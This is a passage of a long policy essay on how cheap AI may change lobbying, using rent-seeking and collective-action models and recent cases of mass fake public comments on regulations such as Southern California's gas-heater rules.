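By the same calculation, neither side would want to be the last to adopt AI. Each expects 0.25V if neither has it, and a side that adopts alone expects 0.64V. When the other side catches up, both are back at 0.25V. A firm whose rival already has AI gains 0.21V by adopting it, or $6.3 million in the heat-pump contest. An AI supplier could therefore charge each manufacturer $6 million. Both would buy, and after paying the supplier each would expect $1.5 million instead of the $7.5 million it would expect if neither had AI.

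Schneier on Security's *Is AI Good for Democracy?* describes this pattern in public advocacy and many other fields. It argues that any advantage one side gains will probably be temporary, while the companies that sell AI profit whichever side is ahead. Part of the supplier's fee is a transfer rather than waste, but the manufacturers still lose the whole fee.

### More rivals and more decisive effort

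Cheaper lobbying can still raise spending by bringing in more rivals. With r at 1, two rivals together spend half the prize's value, five spend 80% and ten spend 90%. How much this adds to total waste depends on what had kept the new rivals out.

Suppose each rival needs $1.2 million of legal preparation before it can compete for the $30 million. Each of n rivals makes V/n² before this expense, so five enter, and they spend $24 million on effort. If AI cuts the entry cost to $12,000, fifty enter and spend $29.4 million on effort. Total entry costs fall from $6 million to $0.6 million, so overall spending stays at $30 million. Rivals keep entering until the profit is gone, so cheaper entry only moves spending from preparation to effort.

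Total spending does rise if something other than expense had kept firms out of the contest. For example, perhaps only two firms knew how the board worked and whom to approach. If AI gives eight more firms that knowledge at little cost, total spending rises from $15 million to $27 million.

AI could also make effort more decisive. If it helps a firm find the argument or evidence most likely to persuade the board, a given lead in effort may win more often. For two rivals, a rise in r from 1 to 1.5 increases spending from $15 million to $22.5 million. But r could also fall. Officials who receive millions of pages might stop giving any weight to volume, which would reduce the incentive to produce it. It is hard to predict which effect will be larger, but it probably depends on whether the agency can still judge the quality of filings regardless of their length.

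Laboratory evidence suggests that people spend more when effort is more decisive. In a 1989 experiment by Millner and Pratt, which Baye and colleagues re-examined, pairs of players together spent 56% of the prize's value when r was 1 and 84% when r was 3. The model predicts 50% and 100%.

AI agents might play Tullock contests differently from people, but *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, May 2026) found no published comparison of language models and people in these contests. In "beauty contests", games where players guess a fraction of the average guess, models came closer to the Nash equilibrium than people did. If the same is true of lobbying, their spending may follow the formula more closely than human spending does, but this is a guess based on a different game.

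### Why do lobbyists spend so little?

The model does much worse outside the laboratory. Organisations typically spend only a small fraction of what they stand to gain, a mismatch known as the Tullock paradox. If two rivals together spend 1% of a prize, the formula implies r is 0.02. A firm that doubled its effort would then raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 50.3%.

Perhaps effort does matter that little, because most decisions depend on voters, parties and the merits of the case. AI-written filings would then change few outcomes, however many there were. Or lobbying budgets may leave out much of the cost, such as the cost of India's unneeded factories. Or free-riding within industries may keep the number of rivals low, in which case AI could raise spending a lot by making it easier to take part.

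Rivals also spend less relative to the value of the prize when a contest has several rounds, as when a rule has to survive a committee, a vote and a court challenge. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that if such a contest can end after a finite number of rounds, the rivals' average total spending is always less than the prize is worth. A side that falls behind tends to become discouraged and spend less.

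A more worrying explanation is that officials give in before anyone has to lobby. Groll and O'Halloran (2025), in *Delegation and Lobbying*, model an agency that proposes a rule, after which the industry decides how hard to push back. Let α be the industry's cost of lobbying and β the burden that each unit of lobbying puts on the agency. If the agency would ideally set strictness at *s* and the industry wants 0, the final strictness is s − β/(2α), or 0 if that is negative. (This assumes that Congress has left the agency enough discretion.) With s at 10 and β at 4, the model gives these results, in arbitrary units:

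| Industry's cost of lobbying (α) | Final strictness | Industry's spending on lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 72 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 16 |
| 0.2 or less | 0 | 0 |

As lobbying gets cheaper, spending rises slightly and then falls to zero, while the rule gets steadily weaker. In the last row, the industry gets everything it wants without lobbying, because the agency knows the industry would lobby if it tried to regulate. Small lobbying budgets are therefore poor evidence of small influence. Tullock's contest misses this danger because a fall in everyone's costs leaves the odds unchanged. In this model only the industry lobbies, so no opponent's cheaper effort offsets its own.

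### Is the spending waste?

Tullock's contest overstates the loss to society because it counts every dollar spent as a loss. A bribe, for example, transfers money to an official. But Krueger pointed out that if officials receive large bribes, more people will spend years getting the qualifications for government jobs, so part of the bribe money is lost in the competition for those jobs.

Some lobbying also produces useful information. Hall and Deardorff argued in 2006 that lobbying often works as a subsidy to politicians who already agree with the lobbyist, giving them research and staff work they couldn't afford themselves. The gas utility's engineers may know more than anyone at the air-quality board about how furnaces fail in cold weather, and the board may write a better rule after hearing from them. AI could make such analysis cheaper for every politician, including those with no wealthy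 allies.

Lobbying can give an agency useful information, but Groll and O'Halloran note that the more the agency depends on an industry's expertise, the more it lets that industry write the rules in practice. Extra lobbying may also add little new information. The 75,000th page about a heat pump is unlikely to contain much that the first thousand left out, and the 7.5 millionth even less.

### Becker's case for competing pressure groups

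Gary Becker offered a more hopeful view of lobbying in 1983. In his model, groups that gain from a policy compete for influence with groups that lose from it. A more wasteful policy takes more from the losers for each dollar the winners gain, so the losers lobby harder against it. Competition therefore tends to eliminate the most wasteful policies.

Under Tullock's formula, if r is 1 and both sides have the same cost of effort, each side's chance of winning is proportional to its stake. If the million households in the furnace fee fight could act as one, which is unrealistic, they would have $60 million at stake against the utility's $40 million and would win 60% of the time. If losing cost them $120 million instead, they would win 75% of the time.

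The mechanism favours the better policy, but at the original stakes the two sides would together spend $24 million on lobbying. That exceeds the rule's $20 million net benefit, so even a certain victory for the households would not justify the spending.

Becker's mechanism also depends on both sides facing similar lobbying costs. If AI cut the cost of effort to a quarter for the utility alone, the utility would win 73% of the time despite having less at stake. Equal access to AI would restore the households' chance of winning to 60%, provided they had organised.

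### Could AI destroy rents?

Mancur Olson doubted that competition among groups would keep waste under control. In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), he argued that because small groups organise more easily, a stable society accumulates groups with narrow interests. Each tries to get a bigger share of what the country produces, even if this makes the total smaller, and together they slow growth and the adoption of new technology. Olson called the result institutional sclerosis. He thought this helped explain why Germany and Japan grew so fast after 1945, because war and defeat had removed their old interest groups.

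Cheap lobbying could speed up this process. In April 2026, however, Max Molden argued in Econlib's *AI vs the Rent Seekers* that AI might reverse it without a war. His example is German tax law, which is so complicated that taxpayers have to pay consultants to understand it. The consultants have a strong reason to lobby against simplifying it. If AI can prepare the same returns for a fraction of the cost, the consultants lose income and have less money for lobbying, so reform becomes easier.

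This could well happen where a rent comes purely from complexity. But many complicated tax rules also benefit particular taxpayers, who would defend their deductions even if every consultant disappeared. AI might also make complexity easier to live with, so that voters complain about it less. It can also create new rents while it destroys old ones. *AI-Enabled Rent-Seeking* (Zhang 2025) models both effects. AI makes information easier to get, which reduces the profit from withholding it, but it also makes misleading information easier to produce. In that model, a larger boost to transparency goes along with more rent-seeking in the long run. This result follows from the assumption that transparency stabilizes only when manipulation cancels the boost, so it is not evidence about what will happen.

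Molden expects the incumbents to resist. Tax consultants could lobby for a law that makes AI-prepared returns invalid unless a certified human has reviewed and stamped them, and justify it by citing data privacy or liability.

Such a law could make the rent much bigger than it was before AI. Suppose a consultant charges €1,000 for a tax return that takes €900 worth of work, which leaves a rent of €100. If AI reduces the work to €50 and the law still requires the consultant's stamp, the fee can stay at €1,000 and the rent rises to €950. The consultants would then have over nine times as much to defend, while millions of taxpayers would each have less than €1,000 a year to gain from fighting the law.

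## Diffuse interests and people with no agent

Together, German taxpayers have as much to lose from the stamp law as the consultants have to gain, and the taxpayers cast far more votes. Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why such a group often loses anyway.

### When one member will act alone

Olson compared one member's gain with the cost of the whole campaign. Suppose a policy is worth V to a group in total, winning it costs C, and member i gets a fraction Fᵢ of the gain. That member will pay for the campaign alone if

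Fᵢ > C / V

or, put another way, if the member's own gain (Fᵢ × V) is larger than C. If this is true of even one member, the group will probably get its policy. If it is true of nobody, each member would like the policy but would rather that others paid for it.

Suppose a tariff costs 300 million consumers $10 each and gives 5,000 producers $400,000 each. Consumers lose $3 billion and producers gain $2 billion, so the country is $1 billion worse off. If a campaign for the tariff costs $300,000, any one producer could pay for it alone and still gain $100,000. A successful campaign against the tariff at the same price would save consumers 10,000 times what it cost, but no consumer would contribute more than $10.

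The producers' position is weaker than this suggests. No average producer would pay for a $5 million campaign alone, and 5,000 firms are a large group by Olson's standards. It helps if one firm is much bigger than the rest. A company with a tenth of the industry's output would gain about $200 million, so it would pay the $5 million itself. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, because the biggest member buys as much lobbying as it wants and the others benefit for free.

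Olson doubted that idealism could fill the gap, and used taxes as his example. Patriotism is about as strong as group loyalty gets, yet no major modern state has managed to fund itself through voluntary contributions. He argued that the large lobbies that do exist attract members by offering something outsiders can't have, such as cheap insurance.

Diffuse groups can still win under Olson's logic. Wansley (2015), in *Virtuous Capture*, accepts that firms' rent-seeking explains many regulations, but says that even more impose costs on rich, well-organised industries to benefit a diffuse public.

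### What AI makes cheaper

A consumer who might oppose the tariff has to find out that it exists, take the trouble to object, and resist the temptation to leave the work to others. AI can make the first two steps very easy. A system that reads every customs notice could tell a family what the tariff will cost them, then draft and file a comment for perhaps ten cents.

Better information alone would not remove the temptation to free-ride. Olson thought that self-interested producers would refuse to fund a lobby "even if everyone in the industry were absolutely convinced" of its value.

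A faithful agent might even recommend free-riding. Suppose one more comment has a one-in-a-million chance of defeating the tariff and saving its author $10. That chance is worth a thousandth of a cent, so a ten-cent comment costs 10,000 times its expected return. People sometimes write to officials anyway, because they are annoyed or overestimate their influence. An agent that manages the household budget would calculate the return correctly and advise against commenting. If 300 million agents give the same advice, nobody comments and everyone pays the $10.

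Making comments cheaper would not help much, because the price would have to fall below a thousandth of a cent, and officials would then receive so many comments that each would count for even less.

The advice changes if the principal cares even slightly about other people. Defeating the tariff would make the country $1 billion better off, so a one-in-a-million chance of defeating it is worth $1,000 to everyone combined. Anyone who values a stranger's dollar at more than a hundredth of a cent should therefore spend the ten cents. By comparison, a firm in the valley had to value its neighbours' dollars at 22 cents before it would stop emitting. Free-riding therefore makes sense only for people who are almost perfectly selfish, or for agents that know only their user's budget. An assistant that once asked its user, "Would you spend $5 a year on changes that help everyone?" might behave very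 differently from one that only looked for savings.

An old reply to Olson is that a sensible member will contribute because if she doesn't, others won't either. Olson rejected it because in a large group nobody notices one missing contribution, so nobody reacts to it. The reply is a little stronger for AI. If millions of agents are copies of one model, they will probably give similar advice in similar cases, so each could reasonably consider what happens if they all advise against contributing. Philosophers disagree about whether that is a good reason for one agent to advise contributing, since its advice still doesn't cause the others to give the same advice.

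### Many hands or cheap hands

Large groups can split the work, an advantage that Olson's condition leaves out. *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) shows that this advantage can outweigh free-riding if lobbying gets harder for each person the more of it they do. If the burden on each member rises with the square of their effort, or faster, larger groups are more effective even when the members divide the prize among themselves.

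The tariff shows how much depends on this. Suppose the two sides compete in a Tullock contest with r = 1, and each person and producer decides how much effort to put in purely out of self-interest.

| How a member's costs rise with effort | Consumers' chance of winning |
|---|---|
| With the square of effort | 55% |
| With effort to the power of 1.5 | 3% |
| In proportion to effort | 0.0025% |

AI could keep the cost per brief from rising, which would move lobbying toward the bottom row, and the consumers would then lose the advantage of being numerous.

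The 55% in the top row is not very realistic either. In that equilibrium each consumer spends less than a millionth of a cent, while a real comment or donation always takes some minimum effort. AI could help large groups like these consumers by lowering that minimum, which would make tiny contributions practical. It also helps small groups by making huge contributions affordable. Since AI companies usually charge in proportion to use, AI may well help small groups more.

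### Pledges that depend on other pledges

People can also change the incentive to free-ride. In an *assurance contract*, each person promises to pay only if enough others promise too. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter works this way. AI agents could make such contracts practical for very small sums by finding the people affected, explaining the offer and collecting the money.

Suppose a $30 million campaign would certainly defeat the tariff, and the organiser needs 30 million people to pledge $1 each. Nobody risks wasting a dollar on a campaign that fails for lack of money. But a faithful agent would notice that its principal's pledge matters only if exactly 29,999,999 others have pledged. If fewer have, the campaign fails anyway, and if more have, the principal can keep the dollar and still save $10. Since that exact number is so unlikely, the agent might well advise against pledging.

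In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed the *dominant assurance contract* as a remedy. If too few people sign up, the organiser pays a bonus to those who did. Say ten importers would each lose $1 million from the tariff, and the organiser needs $100,000 from every one of them. An importer that signs gets either a successful campaign for $100,000 or the bonus, so signing is its best choice whatever the other nine do.

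It works less well for the 300 million consumers, because only a tenth of them have to sign. With a bonus of 50 cents, some people will always sign, since they would collect the bonus if nobody else did. But anyone who expects the campaign to succeed saves $1 by staying out. If everyone signs with the same probability, signing and staying out are equally attractive when the campaign succeeds one time in three. The organiser breaks even when it succeeds and pays out about $15 million in bonuses when it fails, for an average loss of $10 million per attempt. That is a third of the campaign's cost, and only a third of campaigns succeed, so the organiser in effect pays the full cost of every campaign that goes ahead.

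A bigger bonus makes success more likely but increases the organiser's loss. Someone still has to be generous, unless the agents can make every signature decisive. They could draw lots to choose 30 million people and require all of them to sign, but then a single refusal would make the campaign fail. Conditional pledges therefore seem more promising for a few dozen importers than for millions of shoppers, though the importers' campaign would save the shoppers money too.

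### What happens if everyone has a lobby

Suppose that AI did somehow organise everyone. Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, built a model that covers this case. Lobbies offer politicians payments that depend on the tariffs they set, and the politicians weigh the money against the welfare of voters. Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale*, an empirical test with the same main title, write the resulting tariff t as

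t / (1 + t) = (I − α) / (β / (1 − β) + α) × z / e

- I is 1 if the industry has a lobby and 0 if it doesn't.
- α is the share of the population that belongs to some lobby.
- β is the weight politicians put on public welfare, leaving 1 − β for payments.
- z is the industry's output divided by imports of the same good.
- e is the percentage by which imports fall when their price rises by 1%.

Tariffs are higher where domestic output is large compared with imports, because producers gain more and the economy loses less. They are lower where imports respond strongly to price, because the tariff then does more damage.

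Goldberg and Maggi estimated β at 0.98 from 1983 data on American import barriers, so β / (1 − β) is 49. Suppose 10% of people belong to a lobby, the industry produces four times as much of its good as the country imports, and e is 2. If the industry has a lobby, the right-hand side is 0.9 / 49.1 × 2, or about 0.037, and the tariff is 3.8%. The table shows how the tariff changes as more people organise.

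| Share of people in a lobby | Tariff for an industry with a lobby | Tariff for an industry without one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8% | −0.4% |
| 50% | 2.1% | −2.0% |
| 90% | 0.4% | −3.5% |
| 100% | 0% | (none left) |

In theory, tariffs disappear when everyone belongs to a lobby, because each group that demands one faces equally well-funded opposition from everyone who would have to pay for it. This is the best theoretical support for the idea that universal representation would protect diffuse interests.

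The right-hand column is less encouraging, because it shows that being left out gets worse as more people gain lobbies. A negative tariff is a subsidy to imports, which lowers the price an unrepresented industry can charge. The industry hardly suffers when few people have lobbies, but when 90% do, nearly everyone with influence is one of its customers, and together they push its price down by 3.5%.

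Politicians also keep collecting money after tariffs have disappeared. Suppose two lobbies each represent half the country. A neutral policy is worth 100 to each half, while a policy favouring one half is worth 120 to that half and 70 to the other. The politicians value a dollar in payments as much as a dollar of public welfare. In equilibrium they choose the neutral policy, and each lobby pays them 10. If one lobby stopped paying, the politicians could accept 30 from the other to favour its side. They would value that at 220 (30 in payments plus 190 in welfare) and staying neutral at 210. Each half therefore pays 10 for a policy the politicians would have chosen if nobody could pay them.

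### Is an agent the same as a lobby?

Giving everyone an AI agent would not by itself meet the model's assumptions. *Trade Wars and Trade Talks* (Grossman and Helpman, 1995), which extends the model to two countries, takes as given which industries are organised and assumes that each organised industry maximises its members' joint welfare. This means the model assumes that organised groups have already solved free-riding among their members. A person whose agent recommends free-riding is represented in the everyday sense but still counts as unorganised in the formula.

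Grossman and Helpman also assume that politicians won't take the time to hear offers from individuals, because the offers are too small. AI could change this if legislators used it to read and combine millions of messages. But the model would still add up everyone's gains in dollars, so a policy that gives a rich family $11 and takes $10 from a poor one would count as an improvement.

The estimated welfare weight of 0.98 implies that American politicians in 1983 already valued public welfare about 49 times as much as contributions, and the trade barriers in the data covered on average only 13% of an industry's imports. Goldberg and Maggi called the weight surprising, though they could reject the hypothesis that politicians cared only about welfare. If the same were true of all policy, organising everyone would bring only modest benefits. But the estimate covers one country's trade policy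 in one year, and trade is an area where importers and exporters often fight tariffs for their own reasons.

### Would people's agents be strong enough?

Some writers expect AI to do the organising as well. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, imagines agents forming coalitions almost instantly among people who share an interest. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit, proposes "representative agents" that model a person's preferences, goals and values. Its example is a law to phase out petrol cars. Each citizen's agent would forecast how the law would affect the family's finances and local air quality. Legislators would see in detail what people want and on what conditions they would accept the change.

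CIP's design has an advantage over filing comments. If legislators consult every agent automatically, no citizen has to decide whether taking part is worth ten cents, so no agent advises free-riding. But the design also gives agents a reason to exaggerate. If a driver would accept the law for $500 in compensation, and legislators pay whatever people say they need, a faithful agent will ask for more.

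CIP worries more about whether agents can represent people accurately. People's preferences are complicated and often contradict one another, and an agent has to know when to stop and ask. CIP's first tests compare a model's predictions with survey answers from particular demographic groups. A model could do well on these tests and still misrepresent a farmer who disagrees with most other farmers.

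In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit (2025) doubts that even accurate agents would be enough, because firms and governments will have agents too. Kulveit argues that it would be strange to expect an AI system devoted to each citizen but none devoted to AI companies or the US government. The agents will also differ in ability if principals can pay for more computing power. When someone sues a large company today, both sides rely on human brains, so a clever individual can sometimes outsmart the company. Kulveit does not expect a cheap personal model to outsmart a much stronger corporate one.

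The argument is also about coordination. A company can design its agents to share information and follow one strategy, but citizens' agents have different principals with different aims and may struggle to act together. This fits Olson's theory. A thousand agents working for one producer have no free-riding problem, because the producer gets the entire benefit of their work.

It is harder to say how much an agent's strength matters. Working out that a tariff costs someone $10 takes little intelligence, so a cheap agent may be good enough for that, but it may not be good enough to negotiate against a hostile expert. Kulveit calls the view a bet and says that a theory of how unequal ability affects bargaining would be valuable. A plan to study this by experiment shrank to almost nothing for lack of funding, Kulveit reports. Kulveit also thinks that personal agents would help somewhat, but that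 people will need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens.

### Why governments listen to unorganised people

Kulveit's argument is part of a larger one in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which holds that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. People vote and choose what to buy, but they also do the work and pay the taxes. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national income, and consumer spending is about 70% of it. If AI takes over most work, a government funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to represent its citizens. The paper concludes that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent this.

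In the tariff formula, this would lower β. Grossman and Helpman include public welfare in politicians' goals because re-election probably depends on it. If β fell from 0.98 to 0.90 while 10% of people belonged to a lobby, the tariff in the example would rise from 3.8% to about 25%. If everyone belonged to one, the tariff would stay at zero. Who has effective representation therefore matters much more when governments need their people less.

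*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that a slow problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with powerful AI to help them. In the most extreme case, where everyone loses power, everyone would also have an enormous incentive to prevent that.

Olson's theory partly supports this objection. If acting costs ten cents, a one-in-a-million chance of saving $10 doesn't justify it, but the same chance of preventing a $10 million loss is worth $10, so even a selfish person's agent would recommend acting. But if people lose power gradually, through thousands of decisions that each cost them $10, no single decision may ever be worth fighting.

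### Those who cannot instruct an agent

Some people could have an agent but don't, because they are poor, offline, very young or unwilling to use one. The right-hand column of the tariff table shows their outcomes, which are worst for the last people without an agent. An official who can consult millions of agents at once may also start to treat the silence of people without one as consent.

Foreigners often have capable agents but little standing. Grossman and Helpman point out that politicians tend to regard foreign gifts as tainted. They also show that a large country would keep the tariff that serves it best even if all its citizens belonged to lobbies, because a large buyer can use a tariff to push down the price that foreign sellers receive, which benefits everyone at home. That tariff is 20% if foreign supply falls by 5% when the price falls by 1%. When Grossman and Helpman allow foreign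 lobbies to contribute as well, the tariff falls.

Future people cannot instruct an agent. Suppose a chemical company wants to bury waste that will start to leak in 80 years and cost $1 billion to clean up. Burying it saves $20 million, which the company offers to share with everyone who lives nearby. If none of them cares what happens in 80 years, every agent will recommend the deal, and it will be Pareto efficient for the people the agents represent. Better bargaining among the living could therefore make things worse for people who come later.

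Businesses face a milder version of this. According to *Rent Dissipation, Free Riding, and Trade Policy* (1995), also by Grossman and Helpman, declining industries are notoriously better at winning protection than growing ones. In a growing industry, the firms that would gain most from protection may not exist yet. New firms can enter later and share the benefits without having paid for the lobbying, so existing firms have less reason to pay for it.

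Sometimes a living principal has selfish reasons to want what absent people need. Wansley suggests creating such allies deliberately. A carbon tax would hurt fossil fuel companies now and mostly benefit future generations, so a direct attempt to pass one is likely to fail. But a government could subsidise clean energy firms, which would grow and later lobby for a carbon tax to increase their profits. Wansley thinks fossil fuel companies may fail to stop this because their managers focus on short-term results, they have less influence in some states, and subsidies meet less resistance than taxes.

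Faithful agents could make the strategy harder, since a fossil fuel company's agent might spot the threat years before its managers would. The allies would also be imperfect representatives. A clean energy firm's agent would lobby for the carbon tax, but just as hard to keep a subsidy the firm no longer needed.

Animals depend on people who choose to speak for them, unless a government pays for an advocate. Researchers can learn something about what animals want, for example by measuring how hard a hen will push on a door to reach a nest. But an animal charity's agent is faithful to the charity, and the charity depends on its donors. If the donors care mostly about dogs, the agent will spend most of its effort on dogs, no matter how many hens a new farming rule affects.

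## What AI-assisted lobbying has done so far

Theory does not settle whether cheap AI helps a gas utility more than a million households, and nobody seems to have measured whether AI has moved influence from one kind of interest to another. Language models could write passable letters to legislators by 2020, and advocacy firms now sell AI tools to anyone who wants to send regulators large numbers of messages. But in most of the well-known scandals, it is unclear whether AI wrote anything.

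### Early tests

*Large Language Models as Lobbyists* (Nay, 2023) describes an early test of AI as a corporate lobbyist. Nay gave GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, the title and summary of a bill in Congress and a company's description of its business. The model had to determine whether the bill could affect the company, explain why, and give a confidence level. If the answer was yes, it also drafted a letter asking the bill's sponsor for changes.

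The model correctly judged whether a bill was relevant to a company in 75.1% of 485 pairs. Most of the bills were irrelevant, so answering "no" every time would have scored 70.9%, only about 20 fewer correct answers. The previous version of the model scored 52.2%. Nay took the improvement between versions as a sign that models would soon do this work well, and models have improved a great deal since.

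GPT-3.5 was far from a faithful agent in Nay's sample letter. Writing for Alkermes, a drug company, it supported a bill to make Medicare, the American health programme for older people, negotiate drug prices. The letter was fluent, but it singled out for praise the negotiation provisions, which could well have reduced what Alkermes could charge.

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner had already tested AI-written letters on state legislators in 2020, as they explain in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Their student assistants wrote left-leaning and right-leaning letters on six issues, including gun control and taxes. Kreps and Kriner trained GPT-3, a still older model, on those letters and had it write more. They sent 32,398 emails, some by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 legislators and counted the replies.

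Legislators answered the AI letters only about two percentage points less often than human-written ones. Reply rates were equal on gun control and health policy, but the AI letters' rate was about four points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. Some of the AI letters contained obvious mistakes, such as one from a "Rebecca Johnson" who claimed to be a single father.

A reply suggests that an office believed the email came from a real constituent, but not that anyone changed a vote. The constituents were invented, so the experiment tested how well AI can imitate voters rather than how well it can represent them. It does show that a letter written with almost no effort gets nearly the same reception as one that took a student time to write. A legislator who knows this can no longer assume that the sender of a letter cared enough to write it.

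More recent experiments have mostly tested AI persuasion on the public, not on officials. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 participants, in which AI models tried to persuade people to do things such as sign a real petition or give money to charity. In one result, the AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points. The experiments showed no sign that the AI's effects on opinions and behaviour were correlated, so a signature gained this way may be weak evidence of what the signer thinks.

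Persuasion by AI agents can overcome the free-riding that keeps large groups quiet. A household's own agent might advise it not to bother commenting on the furnace fee, but the utility's agent could contact the same household and persuade it to sign something. An organisation that pays for enough of these conversations can make a diffuse group look organised, on whichever side the organisation chooses, without forging names.

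### Changes that nobody notices

In *How AI Could Write Our Laws* (Schneier on Security), Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier worry less about floods of letters than about a few words in a bill. They use the term "microlegislation," which the political scientist Amy McKay used for small pieces of proposed law that serve a narrow interest, sometimes in ways that are hard to see. For example, a 2013 Massachusetts bill would have restricted commercial use of data about schoolchildren. Privacy advocates liked it, but Sanders and Schneier say Microsoft's lobbyists were behind it and wanted to keep Google Docs out of classrooms.

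McKay studied 564 amendments to the Affordable Care Act that a Senate committee considered in 2009, along with the positions and campaign contributions of 866 lobbying groups. Some amendments came directly from lobbyists' comments. An amendment was more likely to pass if the groups that supported it had given money to senators on the committee.

Sanders and Schneier describe how an AI system could lobby for a client in three steps. It would draft a huge number of small changes to a bill and estimate how likely a reader is to notice what each one does. It would then predict how much money each change would make for the client. Finally, it would use records of past votes, donations and alliances to work out whom to approach.

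For the heat-pump rule, such a system might find that testing at 5°F instead of 17°F would leave only its client's model eligible. A sentence about reliability in cold weather would justify the change, and hardly anyone would notice that it gave the client a $30 million rent.

People can't fight a wasteful policy they don't know about, so hidden changes are a bigger problem for Becker's hopeful view of lobbying than easily produced letters are. Sanders and Schneier add that AI can't provide a lobbyist's access to politicians or a client's donations, so they expect it to help those who already have both.

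They called this use of AI hypothetical, and no confirmed case seems to have come to light since. That is only weak evidence that it isn't happening, because a successful hidden change would leave little trace. A consumer group's AI system could use the same skill to expose such changes, by reading every amendment and working out who would profit. This would help only if the legislature left enough time to act before the vote.

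### The Southern California vote

The best-known real case is still the vote on gas heaters in Southern California. The South Coast Air Quality Management District, which covers more than 17 million people, proposed rules with targets for heat pumps to make up 30% of heater sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036. Manufacturers would pay fees on the gas appliances they still sold. The agency estimated that the rules would save about 2,500 lives and $25 billion in health costs from 2027 to 2053.

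Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that public affairs consultant Matt Klink hired CiviClick to generate opposition. Klink is a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of SoCalGas. In a sponsored article, Klink said that CiviClick had guaranteed its results and "made the ultimate difference". He did not answer questions about who paid.

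GovTech reports that CiviClick's founder, Chazz Clevinger, said the firm had contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates. That is about one email for every 25 people contacted, so real people could plausibly have sent the emails.

However, agency staff had reasons to doubt the emails. Several messages in different people's names came from the same CiviClick address. Another message thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule the agency had written. Staff contacted 172 people, and only five replied, including the three who disowned their emails.

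Five replies are far too few to establish what share of the comments were false. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't a random sample, because someone who finds a letter she didn't write under her name has more reason to reply than someone who remembers sending it. The agency said it could not draw a definitive conclusion.

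AI's role is just as unclear. The original *Los Angeles Times* report suggested that AI had generated the comments. Clevinger has since denied that CiviClick used AI in this campaign, but confirmed that the firm offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, is "highly skeptical" of the denial. Planning Magazine's June 2026 follow-up, *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, reported that the agency had not definitively concluded that AI wrote the emails.

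Agency insiders thought that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. The rules would have won a majority if two of the seven members who voted no had voted yes. But the board was also under other pressures, any of which could have led a member to vote no without reading the emails. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules, and Takemura reports that SoCalGas and its allies had encouraged mayors to speak out. A US attorney appointed by President Trump had warned the board that he would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. About 250 people joined the meeting, and many of the opponents were worried about cost.

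### Fake comments with and without AI

Officials received fake comments in bulk before generative AI worked well. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, asked for comments on its plan to change net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. It received 21.7 million comments. A campaign against net neutrality generated more than 8 million of them, and one college student who supported it generated 7 million with a script.

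The fakes were easy to spot because only 6% of the comments were unique and seven texts made up 38% of the total. A language model could have worded every comment differently. AI has therefore made fake comments harder to detect, but campaigns could already produce millions of them without it.

Several recent cases would have been possible in 2017. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, reviewed all 17,419 comments on an air-quality permit for Project Jupiter, a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI. Bowling (2026) reports in *New Mexico AG finds 'substantial share' of Project Jupiter public comments* that about 60% were copies of one form letter supporting the permit, and most of those listed out-of-state phone numbers. About 4,700 others, most of them opposing the permit, came from 17 internet addresses.

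One computer had sent 22 comments in the names of public officials, local governments and organisations, and several of those officials said they had not approved the comments. Torrez did not say who was responsible. A form letter is not evidence that AI was used, and unusual patterns appeared on both sides of the dispute.

In August 2026, SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* reported that officials in several American communities were also receiving floods of "seemingly fake" feedback against renewable energy. That feedback, too, could have come from people, scripts or language models.

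The easiest way to inflate a proposal's comment count required no writing. Until September 2026, the comment form on regulations.gov, the main US government site for commenting on proposed rules, asked anyone who attached a file how many people the comment represented. The site added whatever number they entered, up to 999,999, to the public count. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested this on one proposal, and the proposal's count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day.

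Reporters cited 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about federal grants, but the true figure was about 164,000. A technical order about one model of Airbus still shows 656,575 comments received, of which the agency has posted four. Marcum and Haddad can't prove that anyone inflated that number, but they can't think of another explanation.

The San Francisco Bay Area's air district was considering a rule to phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. At least 85 letters raising concerns about the rule came from a software company that uses AI, according to Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*. The Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid the company. Chevron gave the Council about $150,000 in the quarter when it campaigned against the rule, and the Council did not answer questions about what the money was for.

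The district's staff recommended a one-year delay. If the letters contributed to that, 85 were enough, so a campaign may need far fewer than 20,000. Takemura also mentions ten people who denied sending comments attributed to them in a Bay Area campaign run by Speak4, a firm that advertises its use of AI.

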